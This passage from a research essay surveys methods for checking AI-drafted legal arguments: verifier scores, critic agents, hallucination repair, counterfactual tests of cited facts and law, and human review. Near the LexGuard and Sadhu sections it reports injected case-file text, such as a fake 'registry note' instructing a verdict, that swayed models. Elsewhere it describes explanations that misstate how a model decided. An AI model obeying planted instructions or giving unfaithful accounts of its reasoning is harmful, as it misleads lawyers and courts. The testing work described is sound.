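A system can reach the court's decision for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and the way Shi and colleagues built their data makes this easier. They prompted GPT-4 to supplement the facts using the court's reasoning, and asked it to include "Facts supporting final judgment". GPT-4 and human reviewers then looked for descriptions that revealed the result.

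They didn't catch everything. In the shirt factory case, one of the listed facts is that the price of quota had fluctuated too much for anyone to judge the sale with hindsight. The same sentence appears in the summary of the court's reasoning, after the words "The court found that". It largely settles the second dispute, which is whether $5,500 was a gross undervalue. A lawyer preparing the case would have had the experts' valuations and perhaps some price records, but not this conclusion.

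Potential has a related problem, because it rewards steps that lead to the court's result whether or not they are true. The court dismissed Ms Chen's claim. If a step falsely stated that CCTV showed a dry floor, nearly every completion would also dismiss the claim, and the step would get a high score for potential. The correctness score should still catch the false statement. But suppose a step correctly states that one witness saw water. If most completions then favour Ms Chen, the step's potential falls below 0.5 and it fails, because the lowest score decides. A verifier trained on such scores may learn to reject accurate statements of the losing side's evidence.

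The same kind of score is unreliable in mathematics, where researchers can check it more easily. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that accepts a step if at least one completion reaches the right answer. It agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of the steps. Models sometimes reached the right answer after a wrong step, or made a mistake after a sound one. Chance plays a larger part in LegalReasoner, whose completions can end in only two ways. If each completion were a coin toss, at least two out of three would match the court half the time, even after a meaningless step.

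Some evidence supports using potential. In the test on 160 steps, leaving it out lowered the Verifier's accuracy to 78.3%, while leaving out correctness lowered it only to 80.6%. Potential evidently helps the Verifier identify steps that people consider faulty. However, if the people labelling the steps knew how each case ended, hindsight may have influenced them as well.

### The correction in *Chen*

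In *Chen*, LegalReasoner first applied strict liability, under which MTR would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. The system then retrieved Hong Kong's Occupiers Liability Ordinance and several precedents, including *Ward v Tesco*, and corrected the standard to reasonable care.

The corrected analysis still had problems with the facts. It treated the conflict between the two witnesses as evidence that MTR had taken care, and it called the cleaning contractor "qualified", a detail missing from the description of the facts. It also never decided the state of the floor, which the system had listed as one of the two main issues. The analysis still counts as a success on the paper's main measure, because the system dismissed the claim, as the court did.

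Applying fact tracking by hand would change the argument:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Link the step to its facts | Entry 5 (the contractor); entries 9 and 10 (the two witnesses) |
| Check them | Entry 5 doesn't mention qualifications. Entries 9 and 10 concern the floor, not MTR's care |
| Revise the step | "MTR had hired a cleaning contractor (entry 5). The witnesses disagree about whether the floor was wet (entries 9 and 10), which Ms Chen has to prove." |

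The revised step makes a weaker claim about MTR's care and moves the conflict between the witnesses to the legal element it affects. It also gives MTR's lawyer a reason to look for records of how the company chose and supervised the contractor.

### A separate critic

LegalReasoner's Verifier needed thousands of labelled cases. Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, obtained a critic by giving a model a second role. They used the three-part trade secret exchange and the same kinds of score as the earlier tests on coded cases. After a model writes one part of the exchange, two further agents review it:

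1. The Factor Analyst compares the argument with the factors of the three cases and lists any that don't belong. If the cases give no basis for the argument, it must output "TERMINATE".
2. The Argument Polisher suggests how to make the text clearer and more persuasive without adding facts.
3. If either agent finds that the argument needs changing, the first model revises it once.
4. Both agents review the revised version.

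In one test, a model arguing for the plaintiff wrote that the current dispute involved restricted materials and limits on disclosure to outsiders. Both facts came from the precedent the plaintiff cited. In the reflective system, the Factor Analyst detected the error, and the rebuttal relied on security measures, which the two cases did share.

The researchers compared this system with simpler ones on 90 sets of cases for each of three situations. Where there was something to argue, it slightly increased the share of available facts that GPT-4o used, from 87.47% to 90.30%, and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 76.60% to 88.58%. Hallucination accuracy improved most where the current dispute had nothing in common with either precedent, so that the model should have abstained:

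| Model | Abstained, one agent (%) | Abstained, reflective (%) | Hallucination accuracy, one agent (%) | Hallucination accuracy, reflective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 13.33 | 87.63 | 94.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 26.67 | 78.06 | 91.72 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.56 | 87.78 | 93.69 | 96.47 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0 | 42.22 | 90.99 | 98.14 |

Part of the improvement in accuracy comes from abstaining, because a model can't invent facts in an argument it doesn't write. Llama-4-Maverick wrote an argument in 11 sets. If its abstentions contained no false facts, all its errors were in those 11 sets, and its accuracy on them was only about 71%, worse than the single agent's. The other three models improved even on the arguments they wrote.

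With GPT-4o, the reflective system still abstained in only 12 of 90 hopeless cases. In the earlier tests, GPT-4o abstained in 26 of 30 when given a single prompt that specified the phrase to output. The cases and prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clear instructions can matter more than extra agents. Where the facts are already coded, a short program could compare the lists and abstain in every hopeless case.

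The system did much better when the precedents had the wrong outcomes for the sides meant to cite them, abstaining 73% to 92% of the time. Whether it should have abstained is debatable. In the earlier tests, each side was supposed to cite the other precedent when the two were swapped, and a lawyer would probably want that argument.

The order of the final review is also a weakness. The Factor Analyst checks the revised text, and then the Argument Polisher edits it again, so any overstatement the Polisher adds goes unchecked. Polishing first and checking the facts last would be safer.

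### Delete, replace or rewrite

A reviser who finds an unsupported claim can delete it, replace it with words from the source or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these three repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. A model scored each claim against its source, and the system repaired the claims that scored below 0.5. The sources were general documents, not case files.

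| Method | Text kept (%) | Answers that still had unsupported content, according to the main judge model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100 | 93.6 |
| Rewrite | 80.1 | 65.2 |
| Replace with source text | Between the other two | 61.9 |
| Delete | 64.3 | 54.4 |

If rewriting a faulty step failed, the system tried replacing it, and if that failed too, it tried deleting it. Two other judge models ranked the methods in the same order, but all three also labeled most of the error-free answers faulty, so the percentages themselves mean little.

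One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but no arrest date. Deleting the claim removed the prison term along with the date, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported part. In another answer, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with an accurate but irrelevant sentence from the source about its menu. In a legal argument, an accurate quotation from the cleaning log would be just as useless if the step needed to show when the spill happened.

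Where the researchers could compare the system's flags with human labels, only 40% of the flagged claims were unsupported. The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as free of errors. An automatic reviser that deletes flagged claims by default could remove a good deal of valid evidence from a brief.

The repair prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) gives the reviser more choice. It tells the model to correct a claim that contradicts the input, keep one that the input directly supports, and remove an unverifiable one if there is no grounded replacement. It also forbids new facts, and allows changes to unflagged claims only where the text would otherwise stop making sense. The instruction to keep supported claims lets the reviser leave a claim alone if it was flagged by mistake.

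### When a revision only changes the wording

Suppose the shopper's lawyer has a draft stating, "Staff ignored the puddle." The customer saw the puddle and the log has no entry for that time, but nobody has testified that any employee saw it. A model could revise the sentence in several ways:

| Revision | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Staff took no action about the puddle." | New wording, same missing evidence |
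| "The evidence suggests that staff ignored the puddle." | Sounds more cautious but still claims evidence that nobody has |
| "The cleaning log has no entry between eight and eleven." | Claims only what the log shows |
| "Staff walked past the puddle", with a new witness statement attached | Has evidence for the first time |

A real revision either narrows the claim or supports it with better evidence. The checker can test a revision by listing what was removed from the old claim and which evidence entries are new. If both lists are empty, the problem remains.

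*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that the value of revision in general depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked. A model that receives only its own draft and the instruction "check this" has nothing new to work with. Fact tracking should give the model the full text of the linked entries, any entries that conflict with them and the reason the step failed. The survey also recommends measuring how many claims gained support and whether the revision kept the supported content of the original answer.

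### Rechecking the later steps

A later step can become unsupported even if its wording stays the same. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use the term "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a faulty earlier one, in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. Their method records which earlier steps each step relies on and checks it against those alone. It then follows the links to find the steps that depend on a mistake. In mathematics problems, checking steps against only their premises made models 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors.

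MTR's argument that the floor was dry shows how this would work in a legal case. Step A was that, at about 8.30, cleaners had gone over the spot where Ms Chen fell. The records don't include a location, so MTR's lawyer changes this to "Cleaners worked somewhere in the station at about 8.30."

- Step B, that the floor there was dry when they finished, relied on step A and now has no basis.
- Step E, that the floor was dry when she fell, relied on step B and needs checking again.
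- Steps C and D, about spills and rainwater, didn't rely on step A and can stay as they are.

If the model wrote these steps in a single pass, it may have written B because it had already written A. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in legal AI systems, where later reasoning builds on an early mistake about the statute instead of correcting it.

Correcting the first error and having the model rewrite everything after it reduces later errors, but the new text still needs checking. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers with errors, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one, and let the models continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different *wrong* fact reduced later errors about as much, so the benefit may have come largely from rewriting the rest.

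A model that revises a whole document can also damage parts that nobody asked it to change. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five research agents feedback on long reports. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16% to 28% of the content they had previously covered. When Perplexity's agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it, the share of its cited claims that were supported by their sources fell by 56 to 67 percentage points. Better prompts and a dedicated revising agent did not solve the problem.

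It is therefore safer to revise a brief by sending the model one step at a time and putting each revised step back into the otherwise unchanged text. An ordinary document comparison will show whether anything else has changed. The checker then has to review each altered sentence and every step that depends on it.

### When to stop

It may seem sensible to keep revising until the verifier accepts the step, but this gives an unsupported claim repeated chances to slip through. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts such a claim 14.3% of the time, and each rewording gets an independent verdict. The chance that at least one version passes is:

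1 − 0.857^n

After three attempts it is 37%, and after five it is 54%. The verdicts on similar sentences won't be fully independent, but repeated attempts still raise it, because each round favours wording that the verifier happens to accept. This may partly explain why GANDR's answers got worse when Qian and colleagues made acceptance depend on its audit.

Agents can also lose facts during long discussions. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, divided the facts about ethical and news questions among several agents and had them debate for three rounds. In the third round, groups running on GPT-4.1 left out up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the question. Groups running on newer models, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, left out between 22% and 38%. The measure covers only what the agents wrote in that round, and an agent may have left out a fact because it had already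 mentioned it. But a model that drafts the argument from the last round alone won't have those facts.

Zhang and Ashley's limit of one revision is a reasonable starting point, although they didn't test whether two would be better. For an argument based on a numbered fact list, the rules could be:

- If the revised step passes a fresh check against the original pages, leave it alone.
- If no entry supports the claim, delete it without trying to rewrite it.
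- If the revised step fails again, give a person both versions, the linked entries and the verifier's reasons.
- If the verifier and the writer disagree about what a passage means, let a person read the passage.

Deleting a step can leave an element with no support. If MTR's lawyer removes every step showing how the company chose and supervised its contractor, the contractor defence is unsupported. The system should then stop arguing the defence and mark it as open or unproved.

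## Testing whether the cited facts affected the conclusion

A model can reach a conclusion first and then find evidence to cite for it. Its training texts may include many judgments in which shoppers slipped on wet floors and won. Given the supermarket file, it may rely on those judgments to conclude that the shop should have known of the puddle, then cite the customer's testimony because an argument needs a source. The citation would be accurate, and the argument could pass every check on support, relevance and sufficiency.

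Whether the cited facts affected the conclusion matters less for an advocate's brief than for an insurer that uses the model to assess hundreds of falls. If the model favours shoppers because shoppers usually win, it will also favour one who slipped on a ten-second-old spill that the shop had little time to clean up. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, warn that plausible explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its answer and lead people to trust it too much.

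*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a model's reasoning faithful, whether or not the answer is right. The reasoning and the answer must take the same position, and the stated reasoning must causally influence the answer.

### Removing a fact and asking again

To test whether the customer's testimony affected the conclusion, the lawyer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask a neutral question, such as "Should the shop have known of the puddle?" A model told to argue for the shopper will do so whatever the file contains.
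2. Write down what should happen without the testimony. If nothing else shows a puddle before the fall, the right answer becomes "unproved".
3. Remove the testimony and every document that repeats it, then run the model in a new session. In a second version, reverse the testimony, so that the customer saw a dry floor at ten.
4. Restore the original file, change a detail with no legal significance, such as the colour of the tiles, and run the model again.

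| Cited fact removed or reversed | Irrelevant detail changed | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion changes | Conclusion stays | The conclusion depends on the cited fact |
| Conclusion changes | Conclusion changes | The model reacts to almost any edit, or its answers vary at random |
| Conclusion stays | Conclusion stays | Other evidence is enough, or the model would reach this conclusion anyway |
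| Conclusion stays | Conclusion changes | The conclusion depends on the wrong things |

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, varied two features of a simulated war crimes appeal in this way. The relevant one was whether the lower court had followed precedent, and the irrelevant one was how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. In an earlier version of the experiment, the defendant's good or bad attributes did influence human judges at the margins, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Some people think judges should weigh fairness and sympathy, so a lawyer has to decide which details are irrelevant before running the test.

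Asking the model which evidence mattered is much less reliable than removing evidence and measuring the effect. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if they removed it. They then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of a "yes". The model had named the document with the largest effect for only 26% of 200 questions.

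### Random variation and redundant facts

Many models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. If a model finds for the shopper in 80% of runs on an unchanged file, two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a difference between one run with the testimony and one without it may be due to chance. Repeating each version helps, but finding for the shopper in 8 of 10 runs with the testimony and 3 of 10 without it is still weak evidence that the testimony mattered. If it had no effect, a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time.

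Holding the software's random choices fixed makes a run repeatable, but the model may still react to trivial differences in wording. A fairer baseline is how often the conclusion changes when testers reword the case file without changing its meaning. Removing a cited fact should change the conclusion clearly more often than rewording does.

Redundant facts cause the opposite problem, because they can hide a real effect. Suppose that CCTV also showed the puddle at ten:

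| Evidence left in the file | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony and CCTV | Shop should have known | Shop should have known |
| Testimony only | Shop should have known | Shop should have known |
| CCTV only | Shop should have known | Shop should have known |
| Neither | Unproved | Shop should have known |

Removing one item at a time makes the two models look the same. Only the last row shows that the first model needs some evidence of a puddle and the second needs none. *Noiser* (2025) describes a standard pair of measures for this purpose. One removes everything the explanation relies on, and the other keeps only that material. (Researchers call the second measure "sufficiency", but it has nothing to do with the standard of proof.)

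### Swapping the cited law

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied this kind of test to legal authority. They kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the rule, precedent, subject area or contract clause. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model first decides whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

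They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, generally on 30 cases for each comparison. The prompt required each model to name the authority it relied on, and the models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Their verdicts changed much less consistently:

| Dataset | Question for the model | What the researchers changed | Verdict changed (%) | Verdict changed where the correct answers differed (%) |
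|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Did the state violate this article? | The article | 31.0–65.5 | 21.4–53.3 |
| SCOTUS | Does this US Supreme Court opinion concern this area of law? | The area of law | 30.0–76.7 | 33.3–66.7 |
| ContractNLI | Does this confidentiality agreement contain this obligation? | The obligation | 43.3–50.0 | 50.0–66.7 |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five holdings fits this passage? | The name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7 | Not applicable |

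Two articles can properly lead to the same verdict, so an unchanged verdict proves little by itself. The last column is the most informative because it covers cases where the correct verdicts differ, so a model that gives the same verdict for both articles must be wrong about one of them. Even in the best results, a third of these verdicts did not change.

Ordinary mistakes account for part of that. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9% of the main ECHR sample. If its errors on the two questions were independent, its answers should differ in about 80% of the cases where the correct answers differ (0.889² + 0.111²). They differed in only 48.1%, so the model tended to repeat its first verdict. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 69% of the time, and the same calculation gives 57%, close to its actual 53.3%. Inaccuracy could explain nearly all of that model's shortfall.

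The CaseHOLD result is weak evidence that the models ignored the precedent. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cited case's name may be redundant, because the surrounding passage often describes what the case decided.

Another control replaced the ECHR article with a placeholder that had no legal force. This changed Qwen3-14B's verdict in 51.7% of cases, while swapping in another real article changed it in 31.0%. A state can't violate a rule that doesn't exist, and half of the cases were real violations, so an accurate model should have changed about half of its verdicts. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the model reacts to any change. Rewording the question is a cleaner control. It changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model, and for every model this was fewer than the real swap changed.

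### When the model commits to an answer

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find the point at which each model made up its mind. At the end of every sentence of reasoning, they took the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the next word, and converted it into scores for the possible verdicts. A verdict counted as the model's current choice if its score was at least 1.5 times the runner-up's. The commitment step is the earliest sentence from which that choice stays the same to the end:

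| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "yes" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score for "no" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Current choice | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this invented example, the model commits to its conclusion in sentence 3. If it had not named Article 8 until sentence 4, the citation would look like an afterthought.

The researchers never found that order. The models restated the article in their opening sentence, before they committed to a conclusion. This doesn't show that the article guided them, because the prompt told them to name it and the method can't detect a decision made before the first sentence ends. After committing on the main ECHR comparison, the models named the article again in only 20% to 70% of cases. That is also inconclusive, since a model can use a rule without repeating its name.

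### What carries over to facts

These experiments changed the law but not the facts, so they don't show whether testimony or a cleaning log affected a verdict. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models may have decided from patterns in the facts, whichever authority they named. The warning that a correct citation is poor evidence that the cited material affected the conclusion also applies to tests of cited facts, as do the controls for wording and for cases where the answer must change.

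Facts are easier to test than legal provisions in one respect, because removing a witness doesn't change the legal question the way replacing Article 8 with Article 3 does. But a case file usually contains more redundancy, since several documents may record the same event.

In *JPO* (2026), legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, and checked whether the model's cited article, charge or sentence changed as the law required. Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed correctly in 43% of cases before special training, 61% after ordinary training on examples and 83% after training with the paper's own method. Part of the training data came from a teacher model that had seen the correct judgment, which could have taught the smaller model to justify known answers. Prompting the teacher to reason forward from the facts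 gave better results.

### Changes that should and should not matter

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, test both kinds of change on Chinese criminal cases. They also present LexGuard, a system designed to respond only to the changes that matter. They define two basic measures:

- **Invariance:** the share of irrelevant changes after which the prediction stays the same.
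- **Change alignment:** the share of material changes after which the prediction changes.

A model could score well on the second measure by switching to another wrong answer, so the experiments also compare its prediction with the new correct answer.

To test material changes, the researchers built 8,000 pairs of short cases. In one pair, the edits add an intermediary to a bribery case, state that the bribe was for a benefit and have a suspect surrender to the police. The surrender makes Article 67 of the Criminal Law apply, which allows a lighter punishment. After such changes, LexGuard predicted exactly the right set of articles 77.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, the model it runs on, did so 69.1% of the time alone and 73.6% with worked examples in its prompt.

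Because a pair can contain several edits, we can't tell from a new prediction which fact caused it. The paper's breakdown by type of edit covers only 296 pairs, and the correct answer changed in more than half of the pairs classed as "noise". Noise alone should never change the correct answer, so either those pairs also contained material edits or some labels are wrong.

The framework lists many irrelevant changes, including the defendant's gender or wealth and the wording of the facts. But the reported results on irrelevant changes cover only misleading text added to the case, such as a fabricated authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. LexGuard's prediction stayed the same after 26.0% of these attacks, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.2 alone. The paper calls this strong robustness, although about three quarters of LexGuard's predictions changed when they should have stayed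 the same. The measure is strict, since adding one article to a list of four or five counts as a change. The figures are also inconsistent. LexGuard reportedly got 15.7% of cases right both before and after an attack, but in the breakdown by attack type, no type left more than 5.7% right.

Sadhu and colleagues tried a similar attack, adding to the facts a false "registry note" that told the model to find a violation. Five models found a violation in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but they would often have done so without the note. The note changed their earlier verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. A case file includes documents written by the other side, so a lawyer should test for this kind of attack too.

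### What LexGuard's solver can and cannot ignore

Like L4L, LexGuard combines opposing prosecution and defence agents with a solver. Its formal rules contain no variable for attributes such as gender or wealth. If two cases differ only in those attributes and the extracted facts are the same, the solver must give the same result.

As with L4L, the guarantee doesn't cover the extraction. In the description of LexGuard's sample case, police arrested a man for selling 2 grams of methamphetamine, and he had previously been in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. But both agents recorded that he had surrendered voluntarily and had earlier convictions. The solver accepted both statements, so it treated him as having surrendered and as a repeat offender who deserved a heavier sentence.

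Changing "arrested" to "surrendered" in the description should affect the result. Here it might not, because the agents had already recorded a surrender. An unchanged result would show that LexGuard was not using the fact in the file, even though its formal reasoning looked complete.

Running such tests is fairly cheap. LexGuard took 107 seconds and cost about 8 cents per case. At that rate, removing 20 facts one at a time and running the system five times for each would cost about $8 and take about three hours if done sequentially.

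### Which phrases drive the judgment

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, an audit presented at ICLR 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues measured the influence of individual phrases on a model's judgment. Senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case. The researchers then masked every possible combination of those phrases, producing 1,024 (2^10) versions of each case, and recorded how strongly the model favoured its original judgment each time.

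From these scores they calculated how phrases work together. For two phrases, the basic calculation is:

Joint effect = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

Suppose "chased" alone gives "assault" a score of 0.2, "with an axe" alone gives 0.5, both together give 1.5, and neither gives 0. The joint effect is 0.8, the amount the two phrases together add beyond their separate effects. The full method also measures "or" effects, where any one of several phrases is enough, so it can detect redundant facts.

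Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases included those describing another person's acts. A joint effect counted as reliable if it involved at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one, while "or" effects received partial credit. The main score is the reliable effects' share of the total strength of all effects.

The team tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them trained for law, on samples of 100 cases from five datasets. More than half of the effects that phrases in the cases had on the models' scores were unreliable, even when the judgments were correct. In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault, but only 41.5% of the effects were reliable. "With a shovel" raised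 its score for Andy by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both phrases relate to what Bob did.

Those two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net influence of −0.11, but they add 1.97 to the unreliable total because the measure adds their sizes regardless of sign. Such cancellation was common in the study, usually affecting more than 60% of the total strength, so the finding doesn't mean that half of each judgment rested on bad reasons. The "forbidden" label is also debatable here, because a human reader needs the sentence about Bob to know that Andy didn't cause the death.

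A simpler test in the same study, about two men who robbed someone at knifepoint, showed a clearer fault. SaulLM classified the act as robbery when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but answered "Not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's occupation has no bearing on whether this was robbery. Yet more than 80% of the effects were reliable for both the judge and the volunteer, so the answer could depend on an irrelevant detail even when this score was high.

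### Objections to the tests

A model may react to an altered case because the text looks strange. Masking "with an axe" leaves a broken sentence, and the model may have seen few like it in training. The ICLR team replies that masking is common practice in this field, and it replaces phrases with specially trained neutral values instead of just deleting them. But a common method can still have this problem, which matters particularly because the mathematical argument for explaining a model with only a few effects assumes that the model's confidence doesn't fall significantly on masked text.

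A better approach is to write a complete, natural alternative version of the case. *PROSE* (2026) does this for cases in which a charge should fail. A model adds only the information needed to change the legal result and fits it to the original people and events. A self-defence version, for example, must follow from who attacked whom and when. The prompt forbids phrases such as "not guilty", which would give the answer away. The same model reviews each version and can request two rewrites, though it may overlook its own mistakes. Removing a whole witness statement is easier, since real case files often lack a witness.

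Readings of a model's internal state are also open to dispute. When Sadhu and colleagues turned off a correction for uneven word lists, the measured commitment point moved in 8 of 30 cases, although the overall rate of naming the article again stayed the same. The ICLR team emphasises that its phrase effects reproduce the model's score on every masked version, but the full formula has at least as many adjustable weights as versions, so it could reproduce any scores, including random ones. The better evidence is that only about 0.5% of the possible effects were large, which arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee.

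A broader objection is that these tests measure only whether a model behaves consistently, not how it reasons. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) addresses this by editing a model's stored knowledge to create pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and the other not, and checking whether each test can identify the faithful one. Consistent behaviour may be enough for the insurer, which needs to know whether the assessment will change if the puddle is ten seconds old. It can find out by changing that fact and running the model again.

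## Human review before the argument is used

After the automated checks, a lawyer or judge has a draft, its links to the evidence and a list of flagged claims. Whoever signs the document is responsible for all of it but rarely has time to reread all the evidence behind it, so the review should start with the facts that could change the result.

### What to read first

Before any careful reading, the reviewer can make sure that every witness and document in the draft exists in the file. This takes minutes and would have exposed the invented witnesses in *State v. Sandoval*. The rest of the work, in order, is:

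| Task | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open the original source of every decisive fact | False testimony, lost qualifications and allegations presented as facts, where they do most harm | Errors elsewhere in the draft |
| Check a random sample of the other claims, plus any that the verifier flagged | A draft with many errors | A single error |
| Read the file for evidence the draft leaves out | Contrary testimony and one-sided selection | Evidence that nobody put in the file |

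A fact is decisive if an element would fail without it. In the supermarket case, the times of the puddle and the fall are decisive. For each one, the reviewer reads the whole exchange around the cited line and checks whether the source is evidence, an allegation or a lawyer's argument. If a decisive fact has no support, the lawyer may have to change the argument, which would waste any time spent on minor claims.

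The last task usually takes longest because, as *From Process to Evidence* points out, a reviewer can find omissions only by redoing the work. A numbered fact list helps because the reviewer can start with the entries the draft never cites, such as the cleaner's testimony in the supermarket case. The list may also have gaps, so the reviewer should read the other side's witness statements in full and open any document that produced few entries. A colleague who hasn't seen the draft may do this better, since someone who knows the argument may look mainly for the evidence it mentions.

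### How much a sample can show

Suppose a brief makes 200 claims, 40 of them decisive. The lawyer checks those 40, then uses random numbers to pick another 40 from the remaining 160. If eight of the 160 are unsupported, the sample misses them all only when all eight are among the 120 claims the lawyer didn't pick:

120/160 × 119/159 × … × 113/153 ≈ 0.09

The lawyer therefore has a 91% chance of finding at least one. The chance is much lower when there are fewer errors to find:

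| Unsupported claims among the 160 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 91% |

Checking a sample of the claims will usually expose a careless draft, but it can easily miss a single invented statement. Even if all 40 sampled claims are supported, as many as ten of the other 120 could plausibly be unsupported, since a sample of this size would miss all ten about 5% of the time. If the lawyer finds an unsupported claim in the sample, the other 120 are worth checking too.

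At three minutes per claim, checking a sample of 80 claims takes four hours, and checking the whole brief takes ten. If the sample contains an error, the remaining claims must be checked too, which takes the other six hours. *From Process to Evidence* uses the term "verification-value paradox" for this problem, in which manual checking uses up much of the time AI saved.

Sampling works within a single brief because the brief contains a fixed set of claims. But finding no errors in the sample doesn't show whether the tool's next draft will be accurate, or whether this brief left out relevant evidence.

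### Laying out the argument in GroundWork

A reviewer can also lose track of how the evidence fits together. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that displays an argument as a diagram. The diagram uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms, in which *grounds* are the evidence for a claim and a *warrant* is the generalisation that connects them. Other parts of the diagram support the warrant, or limit or rebut the claim.

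A language model extracts these parts from the uploaded documents and links them to their sources. It can also suggest additions, but they enter the working argument only when the user accepts them. The user can mark each part as confirmed, questioned or rejected, or set some evidence aside to see what support remains. The program flags any of the model's earlier summaries that a change has made out of date.

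Vink and colleagues demonstrate it with a fictional Air Force lawyer defending against claims over a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Air Force had failed to report the gunman Devin Kelley's criminal record to the FBI, and the lawyer wants to know whether that failure caused the deaths. She has six public documents, including the trial court's findings, the government's appeal brief and an inspector general's report.

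1. She enters the families' claim that the failure caused the deaths and asks for relevant evidence. Most of it supports the claim: without the record, the background-check system had nothing to disqualify Kelley, so he could buy firearms. Only two items oppose it, both attributing responsibility to Kelley himself.
2. She marks the grounds she has verified as confirmed, and an inference she hasn't verified as questioned.
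3. She adds that Kelley passed a background check and bought his rifle because the FBI database lacked his conviction. The program finds that this strengthens eight items and weakens none.
4. She adds the defence's answer: the shooting was Kelley's own planned act, and it took place 600 miles from the original investigation, five years after he left the Air Force.
5. She sets aside the inspector general's report. Half of the supporting evidence disappears, and most of what remains comes from the trial court's findings and the government's brief.

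The last step shows how much of the diagram depends on one source, but half of the items may not provide half of the argument's strength. The trial court may have relied on the inspector general's report, in which case its findings would not be independent support. The eight strengthened items may also describe the same few events. The families' claim also depends on the generalisation that a man who fails a background check won't get a gun some other way, which these items don't settle. The lawyer could record this generalisation as a warrant, but she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

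For their user study, Vink and colleagues recruited four people through their own professional networks: a data analyst, a business executive, a practising attorney and an immunology researcher. In video sessions of about an hour, each described their work and commented during a guided walkthrough. All four recognised the argument structure as relevant to their work. The attorney said that lawyers usually keep such relationships "in our brains", and worried that a model might make them work rigidly. The study did not measure whether the program helped people find errors or saved them time.

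The executive described "spot checking" AI summaries, especially in familiar areas. Readers may notice mistakes most easily there, but this is not a random sample, and it leaves the unfamiliar parts unchecked. Vink and colleagues list helping users identify missing evidence as future work, so GroundWork doesn't replace reading the file.

### How well reviewers catch errors

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on real case files from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds, so no opponent points out errors. The cases involved companies that buy and collect old debts. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements.

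That isn't enough time. Of the 188 granted judgments the researchers audited, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% needed a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

The researchers then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven requirements. It extracts quotations and tables from the file, keeps only those that a program can find in the original, and writes its explanation from them. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed up to 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. A random half saw the assistant's recommendations.

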